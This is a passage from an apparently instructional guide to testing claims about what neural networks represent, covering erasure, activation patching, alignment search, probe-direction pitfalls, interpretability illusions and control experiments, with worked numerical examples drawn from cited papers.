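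| The output changes much more than with random removals of the same number and size, and related properties survive | The output depends on the information removed, and the target property is the likeliest reason |
| The output changes about as much as with random removals | The test gives no good evidence that the network uses the property |
| The output doesn't change, but some decoder can still find the property | The network may still be using what remains |
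| The output doesn't change, and no decoder tried can find the property at any position the later layers can read | The later layers probably don't need the property for this output on these inputs |

If removing a property from one layer doesn't change the output, the network may still use that property in earlier layers. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did no harm, but removing it from layers 5 to 7 made BERT less accurate at predicting hidden words. BERT may use the information in those layers and no longer need it by the final layer. Later layers may also compensate for a removal, which would make a property the network normally uses seem unnecessary.

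A null result should also include an upper limit on the size of the effect. If the network's answer changes on none of 1,000 independent test inputs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Averages can hide larger effects on particular inputs, as they did for conjunctions. Erasing a property that the network is known to use also provides a helpful positive control.

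If erasure changes the output, something in the removed directions mattered, but the change usually doesn't show how the network used it. Many kinds of damage make a model less accurate, so accuracy can easily fall for reasons unrelated to the property. Giving the property a different value allows a much more specific prediction, such as that the verb will change from "locks" to "lock" when a singular subject becomes plural.

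## Replace the property and test the output you predicted

A predicted change in the output is stronger evidence than damage because damage alone would rarely produce that change. Suppose a network counts the objects in a picture and can answer anything from one to ten. You replace whatever it stores about the count and predict that its answer will change from two to seven. If the edit only damaged the network and caused a random wrong answer, that answer would be seven one time in nine.

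### Write down what should change and what should stay

A prediction should also name the outputs that will stay the same. If you edit a subject's number from singular to plural to turn "locks" into "lock", the model should still use the same verb in the present tense. If the subject was already plural, the same edit should change nothing.

When a network has only two possible answers, an answer that changes can only become the other one, so the evidence is which answers change. In the three-bit network, replacing $b$ with its value from another input should flip only half of the answers, so an edit that flipped all of them would be wrong for the other half.

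You can make such predictions for an erasure too. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* removes a direction that separates text from images in models trained on both, then tests the models on text-only tasks. The removal should hurt tasks where people might picture a scene, such as following directions around a grid, and spare purely symbolic ones. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, accuracy fell by 27.6 points on the navigation task and rose by 5.6 on logical expressions. In BAGEL, removing a similar direction also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on a set of maths word problems, so the damage went well beyond spatial tasks. A probe reached 73% accuracy using only the direction for BAGEL's image-understanding pathway, but removing that direction didn't hurt spatial tasks more than symbolic ones.

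You have to predict the output before you search for a place to intervene. A network with 32 layers and dozens of tokens has hundreds of possible places, and some may give the predicted output by luck. You can choose the place and strength of the edit on one set of inputs and report the result on another. The same study checked its choice of strengths this way, using 125 examples to choose and another 125 to test.

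### Swap activations between two inputs

The simplest way to give a property a new value is to copy it from an input that has that value. This is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a source input and save its activations at the chosen place.
2. Run the network on a base input and overwrite its activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with your prediction.

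Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use activation patching as another name for an interchange intervention. Copying a whole vector transfers everything it holds, so the result is easiest to interpret if the base and source are a matched pair. A narrower version copies only the part that lies along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors, the edited vector is

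$$h' = h_b + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

The edit changes the vector only along $v$, and by an amount that occurs between real inputs. In steering, the researcher instead chooses the strength of the direction they add.

Geiger and colleagues show how much the choice of direction matters with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes two hidden numbers,

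$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose you think that $h_1$ stores the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so copying $h_1$ from the source should turn the answer to "true". But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The network does keep the two inputs apart, just not in separate hidden numbers. If you rotate the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first of these and rotating back gives the predicted answer every time.

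### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score for these tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base-source pairs for which the edited network gives the predicted output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs with the predicted output}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

The predictions come from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that if every variable in the algorithm gets a perfect score, then every possible intervention has the same effect on the algorithm and on the network.

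A score below 100% needs a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does. The tiny network has 16 combinations of base and source, and copying $h_1$ gives the predicted output for 15 of them, so the hypothesis that $h_1$ stores the first input scores 94% even though it is wrong. Leaving the network unchanged scores 75%, because the correct answer is usually "false" both before and after the swap. The output should change in only four of the 16 pairs. Copying $h_1$ gets three of those right and leaving the network unchanged gets none, so a study should report these pairs separately.

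### Learn the subspace from the interventions

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for the right rotation automatically. For each training pair, it rotates the base and source vectors, copies the first few rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the predicted one, while the network stays frozen. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to copy. The version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too, which made the search practical on Alpaca, a large language model.

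One of their networks compares two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural hypothesis is that the network first computes whether each pair matches. Alignment search found a rotation of the first layer that scored up to 100% for this hypothesis. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons, without rotation, reached only 60%. A rival hypothesis, that the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored about 51%, which is chance level.

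These results are the best of three runs, scored on the pairs used for training, and a rotation has enough free parameters to overfit those pairs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the safer practice of scoring the rotation on new interventions. Geiger and colleagues also ran their search on networks with random weights. The search scored at chance when the hidden layer was small, but higher once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A random copy of the network is therefore a sensible baseline here too, and matters even more if you replace the rotation with a nonlinear map.

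A subspace can also get a perfect score by storing the values that determine a property rather than the property itself. Geiger and colleagues took a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, as in "taxi" and "car". They tested whether its ninth layer stores the relation between the two words, and the score was 100%. They then used a second rotation to split the subspace they had found, and part of it behaved like the identity of one of the words, with a score of 97% or 98%. The subspace held both words, so copying it also carried over their relation. In the network that compares pairs of objects, the same check scored only 51%, which suggests that this network had computed whether the objects matched.

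Layer A of the three-bit network has the same problem. The layer holds only the inputs, but if you copy both $a$ and $b$ from the source, the output always equals the source's value of $a$ XOR $b$, so the hypothesis that the layer stores $a$ XOR $b$ scores 100%. Copying $a$ alone exposes the mistake because it has its own predictable effect on the output.

### The probe's direction may not be the network's

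It is tempting to skip the search and swap activations along the direction of a probe's weights. But those weights show how to read a property, which can be quite different from how the activations change when the property does. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two electrodes on a person's head. The first picks up a brain signal $z$ and interference $n$, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the interference:

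$$x_1 = z + n \qquad x_2 = n$$

The decoder $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, but it gives both electrodes equally large weights, although the second one contains no signal.

Now treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two activations in a network and try to replace $z_b$, the base's value, with $z_s$, the source's.

| Edit | New $x_1$ | New $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| What a real change in $z$ would produce | $z_s + n_b$ | $n_b$ |
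| Swap along the probe's direction, $x_1 - x_2$ | $(z_b + z_s)/2 + n_b$ | $n_b - (z_s - z_b)/2$ |
| Swap $x_1$ | $z_s + n_s$ | $n_b$ |
| Measure the difference with $x_1 - x_2$ and add it to $x_1$ | $z_s + n_b$ | $n_b$ |

The swap along the probe's direction moves $x_1$ by only half the change in $z$ and moves $x_2$ the other way, although $x_2$ shouldn't change. If the later layers read only $x_1$, the output moves half as far as it should. If they compute $x_1 - x_2$, as the probe does, the output moves the full distance. The probe's accuracy is perfect in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Swapping $x_1$ instead also copies the source's noise. The last edit avoids both problems by measuring the change along one direction and making it along another.

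Haufe and colleagues call the direction for reading a property a filter and the direction in which the data moves with it an activation pattern. For a single linear probe with weights $w$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the two electrodes, this turns the weights (1, −1) into the pattern (1, 0).

The mismatch can be much worse than a factor of two. In another of their examples, two classes average +1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and have the same average on the second, but the channels' noise is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first. A swap along those weights between a typical member of each class would move the first channel by 0.6 instead of 3, and would also move the second by 1.2, about three times the standard deviation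 of its noise.

A pattern doesn't show what the network uses either. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains which causal conclusions each kind of model supports. If the researcher controls a property of the input and an activation varies with it, the activation is an effect of that property. But if an activation varies with the network's answer, the two may only share a cause. An activation can also have a small weight in a decoder even though the property affects it. If the property sets $x_1$ and $x_1$ alone sets $x_2$, then $x_2$ is an effect of the property but adds nothing to a decoder that already has $x_1$.

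In language models, filters and patterns often differ a lot. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two in 150 probes using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The median was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference between the two class averages was 0.99. The filters also changed more than the patterns when the researchers refitted the probes on different questions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trains three kinds of linear probe to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. Their best balanced accuracies were 81%, 97% and 92%, but the average cosines between their directions were 0.02 to 0.30.

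Directions close to the difference of averages also tend to work better for changing outputs. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that they were about as accurate as logistic regression at telling true statements from false ones and influenced the model's outputs more. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best direction for reading the concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The steering directions were consistently closer to the difference of averages.

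### An accurate probe that moves nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that a regression probe can predict a property extremely well even when the probe's direction has almost no effect on the network's output. They compare three ways of finding a direction for the same property. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared weights. Alignment search learns only from the outcomes of interventions.

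Their theory starts from the principal components of the activations. Coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, so the weight on each can be worked out separately. If $z_j$ is the coordinate for example $j$ and $f_j$ is the target, both shifted to average zero, the best weight $w$ minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, $n$, gives

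$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, a direction with very little variance can get a large weight from a tiny covariance. In a finite sample, even an unrelated direction has some covariance with the target by chance.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One direction has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1 and its weight is 0.25. An unrelated direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its variance is 0.0001. Its covariance with the target by chance is typically about 0.00011, which gives it a weight of about 1.1. This barely affects the predictions, since the inputs hardly vary along that direction. But the probe points mostly along the unrelated direction, so a swap moves the useful coordinate by only about 5% of the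 difference between the two inputs. With a penalty of $\lambda$ = 10,000, the weights are 0.19 and 0.00009, and the swap moves the useful coordinate almost the whole way.

The penalty can also be too strong. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which is the direction of Haufe's pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moves between filter and pattern in a similar way, and reports that results on a set of bird images improve steadily towards the pattern. In Llama-2-7B, however, Emneby and colleagues found a principal component with a variance of 25,570. With 8,000 examples, such a component would have a covariance of about 1.8 by chance, which is larger than the covariance of the useful direction in the example. This may be why a moderate penalty worked best.

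Emneby and colleagues tested the theory on two networks. One is a four-layer transformer that earlier researchers had trained on the output of a three-state hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, a network has to track the probability of each state. The correct prediction for any set of these probabilities is known exactly. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the probabilities and made the smallest edit that would change the probes' readings to chosen values.

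In the other test, Llama-2-7B was given a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and predicted the next digit. The researchers swapped activations between people along each candidate direction at layer 8, then compared the average decade the model predicted with the source person's decade. In both tests, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the edited network's output and the output that the new value implies.

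| Network | Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
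| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On both networks, the least-squares probe has the lowest prediction error and by far the highest intervention loss. Its loss of 13.7 on Llama is the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes come close to alignment search, although the researchers fitted them only to predict the property and used the interventions just to choose the penalty. Choosing among about a dozen penalties can't explain why a probe ended up within 30 degrees of the direction found by alignment search.

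Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably catch the problem. On Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out people, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. But on the small transformer, the least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was still only about a tenth of the ridge probe's, and edits based on the least-squares probe did nothing. Sampling noise can't explain the main result on the small transformer, because the researchers fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The quiet directions must really covary with the target, even though the network doesn't use that covariance. Most of the least-squares probe's squared weight lies on one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which may be little more than rounding error.

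Directions that have no effect individually could still affect the output in combination. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran alignment search inside the space spanned by the principal components with the largest least-squares weights, and found nothing that changed the output. These components held over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight for the small transformer but only 35% for Llama, so most of the Llama probe remains untested by this check.

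Even the best direction gives only partial control of Llama, since its loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical error of 2.5 decades. Some of this error may arise because the study compares Llama's output with the source person's true decade, which Llama may get wrong even without an intervention. Swapping the entire vector would show how much of the error a better direction could remove. The study reports no intervention losses on new pairs, so the scores for ridge and alignment search may slightly overstate how well they work.

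This is a workshop paper that tests a single large language model, and its theory covers regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. Logistic probes may well have a similar problem. Tiwari and colleagues tried a logistic truth probe with several penalties and found training accuracies between 98% and 100%, but the features it relied on changed with the penalty, so they left it out of their main analysis. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose interventions come closest to the prediction. Reporting the final result on pairs not used to choose the penalty is safest.

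### A vision transformer that counts

The opposite mistake is to ignore activations because a probe performs poorly on them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found examples of both in one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, until it was right on every test image. The network divides an image into square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each. It also has a classification token, which combines information from the others and is used to produce the answer.

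The main test uses an image with a square and a rectangle, and the same image without the rectangle. The square is in both images, so copying its token from one to the other doesn't change which shapes are present. But when Huang and Chang copied the square's middle-layer token from the first image into the second, the network's answer changed from one to two, and copying it the other way changed the answer from two to one. Linear probes read the total count poorly from middle-layer object tokens. In the final layers, they read it from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens didn't change the answer. Probes on the classification token also reached over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, though copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

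Part of this follows from the architecture. After the last layer, the answer depends only on the classification token, so the object tokens can't affect it, whatever information they contain. They can still predict the answer because they and the classification token both depend on the same earlier computation, which is the shared cause that Weichwald and colleagues warn about.

The poor decoding in the middle layers is less certain, because Huang and Chang trained each probe on about 750 images, with one 768-number object token from each, and tried only linear probes. A larger sample or another class of decoder might recover the count. Their null result for the classification token in the middle layers is also ambiguous. They suggest that later layers are still adding information from the object tokens, which kept their original values during the swap. Copying the object tokens and the classification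 token together would test this.

Huang and Chang caution that patching shows which tokens influence an answer, but not whether those tokens carry the count or some intermediate signal. Their tests with more objects suggest an intermediate signal. If a middle-layer token held the total, copying it from an image of three objects should make the network answer three. When they copied the rectangle's tokens from such an image into one that contained only the rectangle, the answer rose from one to two but never to three. It also rose only to two when the source image had four objects. Copying one of the squares as well raised it to three in some layers, but copying two squares never raised it to four. They tested 20 pairs of images and say that the general pattern held, but they don't report how often each prediction came true.

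These answers would make sense if the token signaled that there is at least one more object elsewhere. They would also make sense if the token held the total, but the network averaged it with other tokens that still held a count of one. Copying the rectangle's tokens from an image of nine objects would help distinguish these explanations. The network should answer two if the tokens signal one more object, nine if it uses a stored total, and something in between if it averages the counts.

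## Check whether the intervention itself misleads

An intervention can give the predicted output even when the network doesn't use the property in the way the researcher claims. Alignment search learns a rotation before swapping anything, and a researcher could replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible map. Like a flexible probe, such a map can compute the answer itself.

The three-bit network, which outputs $ab$, shows how. Suppose someone claims that layer A = $(a, b, c)$ stores $a$ XOR $c$, which equals the product $ac$, and that the network later multiplies this product by $b$ and $c$. The claim is false because the network never uses $c$. But the supposed algorithm always gives the right output, since $ac \times b \times c = ab$.

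To test the claim, the researcher uses the map

$$(a, b, c) \to (ac, b, c)$$

which is invertible because multiplying $ac$ by $c$ gives back $a$. They replace $ac$ with its value from a source input, $a_s c_s$, and map the result back. The network now receives $a_s c_s c$ in place of $a$, and outputs $a_s c_s b c$. This is exactly what the false algorithm predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. The output depends on $c$ only because the map multiplied by it. No rotation could produce this result, since a rotation can't multiply two coordinates.

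### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If a researcher may use any invertible map at each layer, they can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and of digital images.
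2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output is the network's clear first choice for at least one activation vector.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two steps. It first gives the activations new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, so the result shows which inputs they came from and therefore which output the algorithm predicts. In the second step, the map sends each combination back to an activation vector that no input produces and that makes the network give this output. The third condition guarantees enough such vectors. The map is in effect a lookup table with the answer to every possible swap, and the network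 only has to be capable of giving each answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes. In one task, which Geiger and colleagues had used to test alignment search, the network compared two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the hypothesis that the network computes whether each pair matches fitted its early layers much better than its third. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, the hypothesis fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer showed where the network computes the matches. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

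In the other task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The hypothesis is that the model stores whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers tested four sizes of Pythia, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but a nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with them too. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size.

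The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, including before training began. Linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model improved.

These untrained models violate the fifth condition, so the theorem doesn't explain their scores. The scores are possible because the test counts only edited runs. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained model fails the task as before. An algorithm that matches a network only during edits describes the network poorly. Studies should therefore report unedited accuracy alongside intervention accuracy, and treat a higher intervention score as a warning.

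### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on held-out sentences but scored low when the test sentences used names absent from training, a failure that splitting the sentences at random would not have revealed.

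Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem in their philosophical paper on computational explanation, and they keep a definition of "implementing an algorithm" loose enough for it to apply. They argue that an explanation is good if it predicts new cases, not because it meets the definition. For example, if a child really compares the relations within two pairs of shapes, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Similarly, an alignment is worth having if it predicts what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find it.

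They also remark that Sutter and colleagues found it very hard to learn the maps. That is true of only one of the algorithms, in which the network stores the first object and then computes the answer directly. That algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map. Other alignments scored close to 100% on untrained models, so they were evidently learnable.

### Run the search where it should fail

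The first control is again an untrained copy of the network, searched with the same kind of map and the same number of training pairs. The evidence is the gap between the trained and untrained networks' scores. For the largest Pythia model, the gap is large with the linear map but almost zero with the eight-layer map, so the eight-layer map's near-perfect score on the trained model is no evidence that the model follows the algorithm. A trained network that fails the task is a useful second control, because it has learned to represent words but not to solve this problem.

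Another control is to test an algorithm you believe is wrong. It should give the right outputs on unedited inputs but store a different intermediate variable, as the false algorithm for the three-bit network does. If it scores as well as the algorithm you believe in, the test can't distinguish them. A low score is harder to interpret, because the map may be too small to use information that the network does encode. Further tests by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this was the case for the first object in their network.

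It also makes sense to start with a linear map, then make it larger and more flexible, reporting the score at each size. There is no agreed place to stop. A linear map would miss the onion representations in small recurrent networks, and an unrestricted map finds any variable in any network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear result for Pythia because it follows the model's own progress, but say they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. For language models, using only linear maps may miss little so far. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although they count circles and similar shapes as linear features with several dimensions.

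### A direction that works only when you edit it

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't solve every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which a swap along a single direction gives the predicted output, even though that direction carries nothing the network uses. The network receives a number $x$ and computes three hidden numbers:

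$$n = x \qquad d = 0 \qquad m = x$$

Its output is $2d + m$, which equals $x$. The first number, $n$, tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The output depends on $d$, but $d$ is 0 for every input, so only $m$ carries the input to the output.

Now take a base input of −1 and a source input of +1, and swap along $(n + d)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between $n$ and $d$. The inputs differ along this direction because $n$ differs, but moving the vector along it changes both $n$ and $d$, so the edit adds 1 to each.

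| Swap | $n$ | $d$ | $m$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $n$ alone | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $d$ alone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Along $(n+d)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Both $n$ and $d$, completely | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $m$ alone | −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Swapping along the mixed direction gives exactly the output that the source would have given, as swapping $m$ does. Swapping $n$ or $d$ alone has no effect. Swapping both in full also has no effect, even though that swap includes the mixed direction. If a small part of a representation seems to control the output but the whole doesn't, the intervention is misleading.

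### Test the parts of a direction separately

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that, when the model completes these sentences, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it and copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8, a small nonlinear network, seemed to contribute little. But alignment search found a direction in this MLP that shifted the model towards the wrong name.

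The MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers, which a matrix turns into an output of 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later. Researchers can therefore split any direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and swap along each separately.

The researchers did the same for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They counted a part of this direction as read if the three main name-copying heads read it. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

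| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part that the matrix reads | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the part that the matrix ignores | 0 | 0.0 |
| The whole residual stream at the last token | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
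| Only the part that the three heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Only the part that they ignore | 13.9 | 0.4 |

The direction that alignment search found in the MLP is misleading. It loses most of its effect without the part that the matrix ignores, and swapping the whole hidden layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Alignment search itself isn't at fault, because it also found a convincing direction in the residual stream, where the signal passes through, and that direction keeps nearly all of its effect.

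The effect in the MLP persisted when Makelov and colleagues scored their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so new test data wouldn't have exposed the problem. The untrained control does expose it, because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

The same thing happens with facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part, and swapping the entire hidden layer did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which almost entirely fails without the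 ignored part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common, because nothing stops activations from varying naturally along directions that later layers ignore. But they regard this as a fact about the network's geometry that a good method should find.

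The tiny network shows what the disagreement is about. Let $p = (n+d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (n-d)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then

$$\sqrt{2}\,(p - q) + m$$

Both $p$ and $q$ track the input and are always equal, so their effects cancel. Swapping $p$ alone stops them from cancelling. In these coordinates, the network stores its input in $p$, and the output depends on $p$. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description and agree that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in such a small network. But they find it implausible that almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a language model would contain a pair that cancels in this way.

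Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of separate parts rejects good directions. The output depends only on the combination $2d + m$, so even the direction of $m$ has a part that the output ignores. They calculate that the remaining part has only 20% of the original effect. But this figure depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If you rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the edited vector is (−1, 0.8, −0.6) and the output is +1, which is the full effect. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the result worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.)

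Even with rescaling, the tiny network isn't a good test case, because its output depends on only one direction. The rescaled part of the mixed direction is therefore the same vector and passes too. The test is informative in GPT-2, where the matrix reads 768 dimensions.

They also object that the direction in the MLP flips only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that removing nearly half of the preference is a lot for one component, since three such components would be enough to change the answer. The objection is also weaker against the experiment on facts, where the swaps did change the model's answers.

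Neither side disputes what the swaps do to the output. Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply, also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Sutter and colleagues say the remaining disagreement is about which definition of causality to use. The results suggest that GPT-2 normally gets little or no information about the order of the names from this MLP.

### Compare edited activations with natural ones

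The swap along the mixed direction sets $d$ to 1, a value it never takes on any input. A similar change occurs in GPT-2. The MLP's output along the direction that guides the name-copying heads normally varies little with the order of the names. After the swap, it varies strongly, with the opposite sign to the slight natural difference.

You can check for this by recording the activations on a few thousand ordinary inputs and seeing whether the edited values fall within the same range. The comparison needs to cover the directions that later layers read, because an edit can be tiny compared with the whole vector and still be extreme in one of those directions. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01, moving it by 0.5 is a change of 50 standard deviations, even if the vector's length is 60.

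Keeping each value within its range isn't a complete safeguard. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay among natural activations by construction. This is true of the edited layer if you copy the whole vector, but usually not if you copy one direction. Even the legitimate swap of $m$ gives (−1, 0, 1), which no input produces, because $n$ and $m$ are always equal in natural data. Rejecting every unnatural combination would also rule out good interventions. An unnatural value is most worrying when the effect depends on it, as the effect of the mixed direction depends on $d$.

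An interpretation can be wrong even when an intervention produces only natural activations. In the test of the false algorithm for the three-bit network, every edited vector was one that real inputs produce. Only a control for the map, such as testing a second algorithm, would have revealed the problem.

### Later layers can hide an effect

An intervention can also make a property look unimportant even though the network uses it all the time. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some components of language models are normally inactive but take over when an earlier component stops working. For the task with two names, researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2 that behave somewhat like the main name-copying heads.

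Suppose the main heads add 3 to the model's score for the right name and the backup heads add nothing. If you remove the property that the main heads depend on, their contribution drops to 0, but the backup heads now add 2.5. The total falls only from 3 to 2.5, so the property seems to account for a sixth of the score, although the main heads' whole contribution normally depends on it.

Researchers can detect this by recording what each later component contributes before and after the edit. If some contributions fall while others rise, they can repeat the edit with the rising components held at their original values. In the example, the score then falls from 3 to 0. This second run mixes edited and original activations in a combination that no input would produce, so it needs the same range check as any other edit. Both results are worth reporting because the drop to 2.5 measures how much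 the output changes without the property, and the drop to 0 measures how much the network normally relies on it.

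## Combine the tests: a worked example

Each of these tests can mislead on its own, and running all of them gives researchers many chances to find a favourable result. Researchers should therefore decide the order of the tests, and what each outcome would mean, before anyone sees the data.

### From claim to verdict

1. State the property, the network, the inputs and the kind of claim: that the property is absent, accessible, used, or readable enough for an alarm.
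2. Name the layer, token position and subspace, and list any other route by which the property could reach the output.
3. Write down which outputs should change, which should stay the same, and what result would refute the claim.
4. Check that the network can do the task and that your procedure finds a planted variable.
5. Count collisions among matched pairs and work out the accuracy ceiling.
6. Score the baselines: the most common answer, a control task, an untrained copy of the network, and a classifier that sees only the surface of the input.
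7. Fit several classes of decoder to the same vectors.
8. Erase the property, then check with nonlinear decoders that it has gone.
9. Replace the property on inputs that played no part in designing the edit.
10. Repeat the replacement with random directions, with directions fitted to shuffled labels, and with sources that have the same value as the base.

Step 4 comes early because a broken experiment and a true negative can produce the same numbers. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a preliminary stage that ended before its planned causal test because a 7-billion-parameter model hadn't passed a strict screen of the task itself. Sion searched for the path a model hadn't chosen, and required his decoder to identify the first stop on the chosen path at least 80% of the time. Its accuracy was only 39.9% at first, so he classed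 its failure on the unchosen path as inconclusive. He interpreted the null result only after more data and a different layer raised the accuracy to 88.6%.

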